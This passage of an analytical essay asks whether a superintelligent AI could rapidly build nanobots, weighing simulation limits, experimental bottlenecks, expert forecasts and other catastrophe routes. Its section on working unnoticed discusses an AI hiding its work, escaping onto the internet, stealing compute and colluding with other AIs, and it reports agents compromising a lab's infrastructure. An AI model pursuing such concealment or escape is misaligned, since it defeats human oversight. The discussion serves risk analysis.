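The best way to avoid experiments would be to simulate them. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that physicists already know all the laws that matter for a nanobot, but argues that in practice nobody can solve the equations for anything so large.

The electrons in a molecule all affect one another, so an exact description needs a number for every possible arrangement of all of them. If a physicist divides space into *K* points along each of its three dimensions, *N* electrons have *K*<sup>3*N*</sup> arrangements. Adamantane, the simplest diamondoid, has 76 electrons. Even a crude grid of ten points in each direction would require 10²²⁸ numbers. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so thinking faster would not make an exact description feasible.

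Chemists use approximations instead. Density functional theory, the method used in the simulations of diamond tools, represents electrons by their density in each region and leaves out most other detail. In its usual form, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. If a calculation with 100 electrons takes a minute, one with 1,000 takes about 17 hours and one with 10,000 takes nearly two years. A diamond cube one micrometre on each side contains about a trillion electrons.

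One reader of the essay replied that nobody has to simulate the whole machine at once. Engineers use detailed physics to design a transistor, then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit. An AI could do the same with molecular parts. It could check quick simulations against slower, more detailed ones, and both against measurements available online, such as how water behaves as it heats up.

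This answers the problem of size well, but accuracy is a separate problem. In CBN's experiments with carbon on silicon, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by only 0.06 electronvolts. Common versions of density functional theory often get the energy of a reaction wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more, so the calculation could not reliably predict how often the tool would let go, and the team found out by experiment.

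An AI that knew its calculations were rough could look for tools with a much larger difference in strength between the bonds. That would be a sensible use of the safety margins that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Some molecules seem to behave this consistently, since CBN's other tool never released its carbon. But a tool for placing atoms has to hold its cargo firmly and then release it, so the designer can't make every bond as strong as possible.

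Another reader quoted Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, which argues that engineers can succeed with incomplete knowledge. Drexler writes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table, or pull on a sample until it breaks, and then use physics to design the bridge. He is right, and this weakens the case for requiring perfect simulation. But those tables came from breaking samples, and none exist for the bearings, pumps and tools of a nanobot. Similarly, *Making Nanobots* notes that an experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it.

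### The lesson of protein folding

Yudkowsky replied to the essay that the same reasoning would have been badly wrong in the past. He wrote that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict the shapes proteins fold into. He had thought this was the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had claimed only that an AI could handle proteins chosen to be especially predictable. Then AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that was far from superintelligent, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general.

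Protein folding is the best historical evidence that a superintelligent AI could remove the obstacles. Sceptics were right that exact simulation of a folding protein was hopeless, but predicting the protein's structure turned out not to require it. Anyone who now says that a problem in chemistry is too hard to compute should have to explain why it won't also be solved without exact simulation.

One explanation for AlphaFold 2's success is the data it learned from, about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, mostly by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them. The AI found patterns in these results that people had missed. The published record on placing carbon with a molecular tool consists of a few hundred attempts by one company. An AI might learn more from those attempts than people have, but they can't contain much information about bearings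 or pumps that nobody has built.

Another reader of the essay objected that AlphaFold 2 hadn't fully solved the problem, because it was less reliable for certain shapes, such as long loops, and revealed little about how proteins interact. Later systems predict interactions better. The objection still partly applies, because a nanofactory made of proteins would depend on how dozens of them work together while they move, and small errors in each would add up.

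### Counting the rounds

How much time an AI would save depends on how much of the work is physical. If physical experiments take up a fraction *f* of a project and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

The table applies the formula to a project of sixty years, titotal's lowest guess for Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, with thinking 10,000 times faster.

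| Share of time spent on experiments | Only thinking is faster | Experiments also take a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 7 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 24 days |

The table's figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of the time experiments would take. The sixty years also include long periods when hardly anyone would be working on the problem, and an AI with money could shorten those without being clever. But the table shows why Yudkowsky and Soares put so much effort into arguing that an AI could do fewer and faster experiments. If experiments took up half the time, an AI that could only think faster would shorten the whole project by less than half.

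The number of experiments matters less than the number of rounds, because the AI has to see the results of one round before it can choose the tests for the next. A well-equipped laboratory can run a thousand tests in the same week. If each round took a week, an AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person could put the equivalent of 190 years of human thought into planning the next one, but a hundred rounds would still take almost two years.

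Some problems take many rounds of experiments because researchers can't see one until they have solved another. Moriarty's group never found out whether the diamond tools worked, because it couldn't get a sharp image of the surface. A group that solved the imaging problem would then have met the next one. titotal writes that theorists easily miss low-level difficulties like this. An AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, he writes, because it needs only a computer. In a laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples and look after the equipment, and much of the work is finding out what went wrong last time. In his example, a careless colleague contaminates the samples.

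An AI would probably catch Bob sooner than most people would, if the laboratory had enough sensors. It would still have to wait for clean samples.

### What Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about

The most useful argument on these points was in the comments under titotal's 2023 essay, where titotal and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, both gave probabilities. Kokotajlo agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce atomically precise manufacturing in our lifetimes. But he thought the essay had missed the main question: whether a million superintelligences could work it out in a few years or less.

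| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | 80% | 0–10% |
| A replicator better than ordinary life is possible in some material | 95% | over 95% |
| Superintelligences would actually build something like a nanofactory | about 50% | "no", without a figure |
| They would build it out of diamondoid | about 5% | no figure |

The two men were answering slightly different questions in the second row, so they may agree less than they seem to. Kokotajlo meant a programmable, general-purpose factory "dramatically more impressive" than living things. titotal meant something that copied itself and was more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and said he had no idea how impressive such things could get. A modestly improved microbe would meet titotal's definition but fall far short of Kokotajlo's.

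A commenter called Muireall explained that diamondoid machines are supposed to place atoms reliably because they are stiff. With softer materials, each step works only some of the time, molecules arrive by drifting, and the system needs repair and recycling like a living cell. A replicator made without diamond is therefore more plausible but less like the one in the stories. A few weeks later, Yudkowsky commented that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond. The new term covers more possible machines, but using it doesn't solve the problem of how to build them.

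Kokotajlo thought it quite likely that diamond nanofactories were possible, but gave only about a one in twenty chance that superintelligences would build their nanofactory from diamond, because some other material would probably be good enough and much easier. So the two men did not disagree much about the particular machines in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay.

They mainly disagreed about what would take the time. Kokotajlo imagined a galactic empire of superintelligences working for a million years, which both men agreed would succeed if success was possible at all. He then asked how far the resources could be cut before the project failed. He said that nobody knows, so estimates should span many powers of ten, and that a million superintelligences could do so much more than humanity had that they might well succeed. He expected insight to come easily and thought either experimental data or computing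 power would limit progress.

This is a reasonable way to think about something so uncertain, and it shows that titotal shouldn't be very confident. But it doesn't support 50 per cent in particular, because when one spreads uncertainty over many powers of ten, the answer depends on where the range starts and stops. Kokotajlo admitted to having no basis for the figure and said that titotal had none for his either.

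titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck and described a dilemma. If the AI hires people to work in laboratories, the work goes at a human pace. If it wants to do without them, it has to build a specialised automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the people would serve only as hands while the AI did the planning. With a whole nation obeying it, he thought, a million superintelligences might build the automated laboratory in under a year, or in a couple of years at most.

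They also disagreed about whether a million superintelligences would exist by 2030, as Kokotajlo expected. titotal called this "a very wild claim" and doubted that so many AIs would cooperate even if they existed, since some might gain by revealing the plan to humans. Evidence about nanotechnology could not settle this disagreement, but evidence about how much AI speeds up research has accumulated since 2023.

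### Faster work on computers

Protein design has advanced the most. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. In 2025 Baker's group reported that it had designed enzymes from scratch, with the help of AI, to break ester bonds, a common type of chemical bond. The group still had to make and test its designs in the laboratory. Results like this make the first stage of Yudkowsky's beaker method more believable than it was in 2008, but nobody has designed a protein that builds anything like diamond.

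Simulation has also become much faster. Neural networks trained on density functional theory calculations can reproduce their results thousands of times more quickly. In 2025 Meta and its partners released over 100 million such calculations, on groups of up to 350 atoms, as training data. A designer could use networks like these to screen far more tools than Freitas and Merkle ever could. However, the networks also reproduce the theory's errors, so they don't solve the problem of the missing 0.06 electronvolts. FermiNet, which a reader of *Making Nanobots* recommended, uses a neural network to approximate the full quantum equations directly. It can be more accurate, but so far it suits only fairly small groups of atoms.

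The fastest progress may be in research on AI itself, where the experiments also run on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its AI agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every one its human researchers put in, and each researcher who ran experiments was running more than ever. OpenAI notes that its supply of computers had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in experiments was due to the agents.

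Even so, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the steps that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck as the others speed up, as in the shopping example. It doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as the coding and experiments it measured. Computer research is the easiest case for an AI because it needs no samples or glassware, and a failed run wastes only computing time.

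Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested open-ended research, a skill that matters more for inventing a new technology. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days for each, $3,000 of credit to run the model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

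The agents' mistakes are more informative than the scores. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. AI reviewers then pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the work. They also used less than half of their credit for running the model. A second test on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went much the same way.

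An AI trying to replace experiments with thought would need the judgment these agents lacked, because it would have to recognise that an approach had failed and choose a better one. But the study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. The agents were also far from superintelligent, and newer models may do better, so the results are weak evidence about a machine that thinks better than any human scientist.

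### Faster work in laboratories

There is less evidence from physical laboratories. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. After examining the published data, other chemists argued that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials, mainly because its software had misinterpreted the X-ray measurements. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly enough, but it took experienced people to find the errors in the software's analysis.

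A more encouraging example came in February 2026. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find cheaper mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. It tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by 40 per cent. This closely matches the approach Yudkowsky and Soares describe, with thousands of tests run side by side in a few rounds. But the robots already existed, people helped handle the supplies, and the chemistry was well understood. Each mixture also needed only a tiny well in a plastic plate and gave a clear measurement.

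Mechanosynthesis has none of these advantages yet. CBN's microscope needs extreme cold and a vacuum, and it places one carbon pair at a time. Pipetting robots wouldn't help, and a company can't simply order a thousand such microscopes. Somebody could eventually build many of them or design a device that tests many tools at once, and an AI might well come up with such a device. That would be the book's "faster laboratory", but building it would take parts, factories and time before it could speed up the research.

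The evidence so far favours the argument that experiments are the bottleneck, at least for the present and the near future. AI has made some calculations thousands of times faster, but it has sped up laboratory work much less, except where the equipment was already automated. *Making Nanobots* limits its claim to the next several years and lists developments that could change it: factories that can switch to new products without refitting, robots that can do human jobs, better control over living cells, powerful quantum computers and more research on nanomachines. CBN's experiments are a small step towards the last of these.

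### Working without being noticed

Yudkowsky's beaker method needs only a few emails and one unwitting helper, so the AI must get things right almost the first time. Each extra attempt means more orders, deliveries and people who might wonder what they are making. If each attempt carried a 2 per cent chance that somebody would notice, the chance of discovery would be about 18 per cent over ten attempts and 87 per cent over a hundred. The 2 per cent is invented, but at any such rate the risk would grow with the number of attempts.

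*Making Nanobots* argues that the AI could not disguise its work as something harmless, because the data it needs can come only from experiments on nanomachines. Disguise would work better at the protein stage, since thousands of laboratories already order unusual proteins for legitimate reasons, but a private order for cryogenic microscopes would be much harder to explain.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that an AI that escaped onto the internet might face a circular problem. With limited computing power, it would need nanotechnology to build more computers, but it would need more computers to design the nanotechnology. It could rent or steal computing power, though, and an AI working inside a large company would have plenty.

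Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could watch a more powerful AI by reading its memory and messages. He adds that a superintelligence might face billions of other capable AIs with reasons to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those AIs to side with one another against humans. An incident in July 2026 partly supports both sides. OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which shows that AI systems can do serious damage before anyone notices. The company then shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. The incident happened in software, where an AI can hide far more easily than in a laboratory full of people.

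Kokotajlo said that he had never assumed secrecy, and that secrecy would probably make the work significantly harder. In his scenario, a million superintelligences had a nation of humans to serve them. titotal asked why nobody in that nation would warn the rest of the world, and why an AI with so much control over people would need nanotechnology at all. Kokotajlo put off answering the first question to keep to the main argument. He had in effect accepted part of the second at the start, when he wrote that if nanotechnology took ten years or longer, the superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over.

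## What expert reviews, surveys and past forecasts say

National academies can consult specialists in every field involved, so their assessments should be more reliable than the guesses of Kokotajlo and titotal. Reports from two academies covered molecular nanotechnology in the 2000s, and a grant-making organisation looked into it in 2015. All three assessments were brief, and none settled the question.

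### Three formal assessments

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the British government in 2004. Nearly all of their report concerns ordinary nanoscale materials, and only two pages deal with self-copying machines. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reprints the passages on these machines. One passage places fears of grey goo "in the realm of science fiction" and says that the reviewers had found no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible. Another, in an annex, says that "most of the scientific community" believes the proposal "to be impossible". But the annex itself reaches only the much weaker conclusion that the machine is "well beyond the current state of knowledge".

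The annex repeats Smalley's two objections about fingers and adds two more. The chemist George Whitesides doubted that so small a machine could handle the energy it would take in and give off at each step, and the reviewers thought that collisions with surrounding molecules would severely limit its accuracy. They gave no calculation for either objection. According to GiveWell, the two pages cite only the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and Whitesides's opinion. That is weak support for a statement about what most scientists believe. The reviewers also had in mind a machine that could make any object from surrounding atoms, which Drexler says he never proposed.

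In 2003, the US Congress asked the National Research Council to study whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture things. The Council's committee answered in 2006, in four pages of a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. It found no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But many of the key ideas had not been tested in experiments, so the committee thought nobody could reliably predict how well Drexler's proposed machines would perform.

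The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to modern studies of "space elevators", cables that would carry loads into orbit. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether anyone will build what Drexler described. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory, and CBN has since done such experiments with carbon on silicon.

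Drexler later said that leading figures in American nanotechnology first tried to prevent the study and then pressed for a negative result. He also said that the recommendation to fund research disappeared from the report's summary. Drexler had a stake in the outcome, but the report doesn't read as if the committee was determined to dismiss him.

Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the third assessment in June 2015 while looking for neglected risks to work on. It called the assessment a shallow investigation and based it mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Moriarty, Jones and Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who also advised Open Philanthropy. Most found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Open Philanthropy concluded that there was "no scientific consensus" on this and knew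 of no generally accepted proof or refutation. It was "highly uncertain" whether grey goo was feasible, whether the new manufacturing methods would help anyone make it, and whether anyone would want to.

This is the most openly doubtful of the three reports, partly because its researchers did not try to judge the technical arguments themselves. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the report, disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford. The report is good evidence that informed people disagreed in 2015, but much weaker evidence about who was right.

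### Factories that stay where they are

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which the British reviewers cited, Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanotechnology industry could grow very quickly without making a machine that roams free. They wrote that a nanofactory need have "no ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation". It would sit in a building, like any other factory, and run on prepared chemicals. Freitas (2006) quotes the paper at length in *Molecular Manufacturing*.

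The growth comes from nanofactories that build more nanofactories. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler estimated how fast they might multiply. A conveyor carrying molecules spaced one nanometre apart at 10 centimetres a second would deliver 100 million a second to each device. Drexler reduced this to a million a second to allow for the slower work of joining small parts into larger ones. A nanofactory about a metre across could then make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, if it had enough power and cooling. Ten rounds would take under three hours and produce about a thousand nanofactories.

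Power supply would seriously limit how fast nanofactories could multiply. If each one weighed 100 kilograms and needed Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules to build each kilogram, it would use 10 megawatts while making a copy, and a thousand of them would use as much power as ten large power stations produce. Growth on this scale would depend on an electricity company, which could cut off the supply.

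A nanofactory would need a lot of extra equipment to become grey goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, listed five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in a single tiny package: moving through its surroundings, keeping out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them, breaking down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and building with them. A nanofactory has the last of these abilities, but its small building devices would stop working as soon as somebody removed or unplugged them. The Center therefore claimed that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident".

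The word "absolutely" is too strong. The argument depends on nobody having a reason to build a free-roaming replicator, but somebody might want one to clean up an oil spill or, like the company in *Prey*, to sell to an army. A machine built on purpose could still escape by accident. Phoenix and Drexler argued only that such replicators were unlikely, because designers would have "great difficulty and little incentive" to make them.

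They worried more about deliberate harm, mostly from weapons other than grey goo. Phoenix told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that nanofactories might be used to make mosquito-like machines carrying a deadly substance. He also feared that a country might attack a rival to stop it from getting the technology first. He thought these dangers would come well before grey goo, though he expected someone would eventually try to make it. The Center compared people who would try this to the hobbyists who release computer viruses.

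The 2004 paper says free-roaming replicators could be built and calls for a ban on anything resembling a dangerous one, so the British academies were not quite right to write that Drexler had "retracted his position" on grey goo in it. Freitas, who had proposed a moratorium four years earlier, agreed about the ban but pointed out that a safe version of a technology never rules out a dangerous one. He expected governments to regulate the products of nanofactories according to their danger, just as they let anybody buy a highway flare but restrict nuclear explosives to a few countries.

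Phoenix and Drexler's point about incentives depends on the builders being human. A hostile superintelligence would not care that grey goo has no commercial value. But if it mainly wanted to make its own computers without human help, as Yudkowsky supposes, it could use a nanofactory in a building instead. It would need free-roaming machines only as a weapon, and it would have other weapons to choose from.

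The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought anyone following the field closely would see dangerous abilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. They disagreed about how likely secret development was. Phoenix said a secret project could hire competent but little-known chemists, whose silence nobody would notice, and might succeed within ten years. Marblestone thought missing chemicals, money and researchers' time would reveal such a project. He added that secrecy would slow the science, because early progress often comes from discoveries that no central plan would include.

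### The 2008 survey

The best-known estimates of the danger come from an informal questionnaire that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute handed out at a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. Participants estimated the probability that various causes would wipe out humanity before 2100. The median estimate for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology was 5 per cent, the same as for superintelligent AI and higher than for an engineered pandemic (2 per cent) or nuclear war (1 per cent). The median for a nanotechnology accident was 0.5 per cent.

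The survey is real evidence that some informed people took the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large the danger is. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most scientists, and few of the attendees were specialists in nanoscale chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take the results too seriously. They also excluded blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some people skipped a question to mean zero.

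The 5 per cent also covers more than nanobot swarms, because "nanotechnology weapons" could mean anything that advanced factories might produce, including drones and cheap missiles. The accident figure, which is closer to the traditional grey goo story, is ten times lower. This fits Phoenix and Drexler's view that misuse matters more than accidents.

Later surveys mostly leave out nanotechnology. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, had separate questions about AI, nuclear weapons and both natural and engineered pathogens, but none about nanotechnology. In *Why won't nanotech kill us all?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked why a danger that had been among the most feared fifteen years earlier was now rarely discussed. One commenter replied that the technology had advanced much more slowly than the people afraid of it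 had expected, and another wondered whether AI might speed it up again. The lack of recent estimates makes the 2008 figure out of date but doesn't refute it, because surveys can drop a danger that hasn't become any smaller.

### Dates that have passed

Forecasts are easier to check than probabilities of extinction. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online essay, Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist in 30 years. By 1999 he was reportedly giving a date of about 2013, though some later accounts say 2015, and both dates have passed.

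Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Ben Garfinkel quotes the original passage, which Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky gives Drexler's date for nanotechnology and then writes, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". A review in the Guardian wrongly had him expecting nanotechnology to destroy humanity by that year, while titotal correctly takes 2010 as his date for the technology's arrival.

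The Guardian's version has some basis, however. Yudkowsky went on to call deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty" and expected humanity either to create a superintelligence or to wipe itself out. But he set no date for this and allowed for several rounds of war and recovery first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology the technology "most likely to wipe out the human race" and wanted to finish an AI by 2010, before nanotechnology arrived. He described 2010 as a probable deadline and thought it "equally possible" that both technologies would develop more slowly.

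He explained the date by referring to a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He thought events had overtaken the graph, because IBM researchers had already spelled out their company's name in xenon atoms. Moving atoms around on a cold surface turned out to be very far from building machines with them. He also wrote that a small file from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that "would give us nanotechnology overnight". The beaker scenario in his 2022 essay is much the same idea, except that the information comes from a superintelligence instead of the future.

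Garfinkel admits that he picked out Yudkowsky's poor predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. Yudkowsky's website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, so it would be unfair to hold him to the date now. But Garfinkel also cites a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with nanotechnology could plausibly increase economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. If energy use grew in proportion, that economy would need the power of about five million suns. Economic output can grow faster than energy use, but for the claim to make sense, it would have to grow almost independently of it.

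Others made similar forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that nanotechnology-based manufacturing devices would be able to make almost any physical product in the 2020s, a forecast Philip Ball quotes in his Aeon essay *Techno-pipe dreams*. The interviews and documents that GiveWell collected contain several more forecasts, including some from sceptics.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
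|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers in 30 years | Missed |
| Drexler, by 1999 | Nanotechnology around 2013 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, by 2004 | A fabricator "within a decade is plausible" | None appeared |
| Jones, 2004 | No synthetic life better adapted than natural life for at least 20 years | Correct |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Devices that make almost any product, in the 2020s | Just over three years left, and nothing close |
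| Nanofactory Collaboration | Commercial nanofactories by 2030 | Earlier stages overdue |
| Marblestone, 2014 | Serious risks "extremely unlikely" within 10 years | Correct |
| Moriarty, 2014 | Small 3D objects, built atom by atom, in perhaps 30 years | Open |

All the enthusiasts' dates were too early, which is a good reason to distrust the next one. The sceptics did better, but it is usually safe to predict that a difficult technology will not arrive soon. Moriarty's forecast may even prove too pessimistic, although it described what he hoped for on an optimistic view. CBN had built chains of four carbon atoms only twelve years after he made it. Time's *The Dark Side of Science* recalls that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed practical nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The first reactor ran nine years later. The same article calls a plague of runaway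 nanobots unlikely but says that it would break no basic scientific law.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of starting a well-funded, well-organised programme. Nobody has started one, so this more recent forecast can't be checked. Drexler blames the delay on confusion about whether the machines are possible. Jones thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard, though he accepts that ambitious, uncertain projects struggle to get money.

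The budgets give Drexler's complaint some support. The US government planned to spend more than $1.5 billion on nanotechnology in 2015, none of it on a focused effort to build his kind of factory. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years, or about 1 per cent of the 2015 budget each year, would significantly enlarge the field. Lack of money could explain the delay, but it isn't evidence that the technology would have worked.

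Meanwhile the word "nanotechnology" came to mean something other than Drexler's machines. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, Harper reviews his own archive of conference papers and market reports and finds that the investment bubble burst and the label faded, while the useful parts became tools, materials and industrial processes. An article in Chemistry World similarly describes nanotechnology as mainstream three decades after *Nanosystems*, with no sign of the machines Drexler described.

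Ball writes that people feared grey goo at the end of the 1990s much as they now fear superintelligent AI, and he warns readers not to be taken in by Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" a second time. The two sets of promises and fears do sound alike, and some of the same people voiced both. But nanotechnology disappointed because nobody could build the machines, whereas AI systems exist and keep improving, so the comparison gives more reason to doubt the nanobots in an AI story than the AI itself.

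### Who has done the experiments

Few of the people who argue about nanobots have ever handled anything at that scale. By a rough count, five of the sixteen most prominent have done nanoscale experiments: Smalley, Whitesides, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone. Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and Phoenix are designers and theorists, although Freitas and Merkle have recently put their names to CBN's experimental papers. titotal simulates materials, and Dyson was a theoretical physicist. Yudkowsky, Soares, Kokotajlo, Finney and Joy came to the subject from computing, AI or forecasting. (bhauth writes under a pseudonym, so it is hard to say.)

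All five experimenters doubted that such machines would arrive soon, but only Smalley is known for calling them impossible. Marblestone thought molecular manufacturing appeared compatible with the known laws of physics, and Jones takes living cells as proof that machines can work at this scale. Laboratory experience seems to make people more pessimistic about how long the work will take than about whether physics allows it.

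That experience deserves a lot of weight when judging difficulty, as Moriarty's ten months on diamond showed. But experimenters judge difficulty by the methods they know, and nobody in the earlier debate seems to have expected CBN's inverted microscope.

In a 2011 interview, Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis, and he gave Drexler "significant kudos" for the idea of driving single-atom chemistry by mechanical force, which he called "demonstrably valid". But he still described himself as a sceptic. He said that Drexler had chosen his materials carefully, and that he saw no reason to think a method suited to them would work for almost everything else, or that anyone could scale it up to make large objects.

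## Physical harms that analysts rate as more plausible

Recent assessments of how AI might cause a catastrophe seldom mention nanobots. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the routes experts usually name: biological or chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and a rogue AI that people can't shut down. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, includes nuclear weapons and engineered biology among human-made threats.

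These routes need fewer inventions than a nanobot swarm. The table shows which parts of each route already exist and which parts someone would still have to invent or obtain.

| Route | Exists already | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobot swarm | Designs, simulations and short chains of carbon atoms on silicon | A working machine and nearly everything after it |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Some mirror-image molecules, and ordinary bacteria to imitate | A living mirror-image cell |
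| Ordinary pathogens | Organisms that copy themselves, spread and survive in the body | For extinction, a way to reach isolated people |
| Nuclear weapons | More than 12,000 warheads | Control of them, and enough of them to kill everyone |
| Heat-trapping gases | Industrial production | Production on a vast scale without anyone stopping it |
| Small armed drones | Millions made each year | Factories that run without people |

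An attack that requires no new technology can still be very hard to carry out. Launching a nuclear missile takes no new physics, for example, but governments guard their missiles closely.

### Pathogens

A virus already does most of what nanobots do in the stories, and it is about a tenth as wide as a one-micrometre nanobot. It works without an engine or fuel because the living cell it takes over supplies the energy, the raw materials and most of the copying machinery, and infected people carry it from place to place. The covid virus reached nearly every country within a few months of its discovery, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people.

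No recorded pandemic has come close to killing everyone, partly because survivors become immune and some communities are hard to reach. But analysts worry that AI could help somebody cause a worse outbreak. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced in February 2026, noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts also found it hard to tell how much practical obstacles still held novices back.

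Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that month which tested some of those obstacles. They gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the others. That is about four people against five, so the trial doesn't show that AI made novices worse, and it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain this.

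The trial took place in mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. The trial measured what beginners could do at a laboratory bench with older models, so the two findings are compatible. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

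AI could help someone carry out a terrible attack using a known disease, without any new science, which makes this a more urgent worry than nanobots. A pathogen that threatened humanity's survival would have to be far worse than any in the historical record, so that danger, like nanobots, depends on an invention.

### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium is the closest thing in biology to a replicator that natural defences might not stop. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. On its own, it would work as well as its ordinary counterpart. But a molecule that has to fit closely against another usually won't fit the mirror version of the other, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove.

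Adamala and colleagues warned in Science in December 2024 that this mismatch might protect mirror bacteria from much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. The 38 authors included researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was major.

Adamala and colleagues worry, in part, that immune cells would struggle to cut up mirror proteins, much as Freitas argued they would with diamond. In experiments, these proteins resist cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would stay and multiply, in people and in many kinds of animals and plants.

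Outdoors, the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect mirror cells, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might leave them alone. This protection could matter more than fast growth. As an invented example, suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and die at the same rate, so their numbers stay level. A mirror strain that found less to eat might divide only every two days. If deaths alone would halve its numbers only every four days, the strain would still double every four days, and one cell would become a billion in four months if the food lasted.

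Food would limit a mirror bacterium to some extent, because it would struggle to use many of the sugars and proteins that other living things produce. But many common bacteria can grow on simple substances that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think natural environments contain enough of these.

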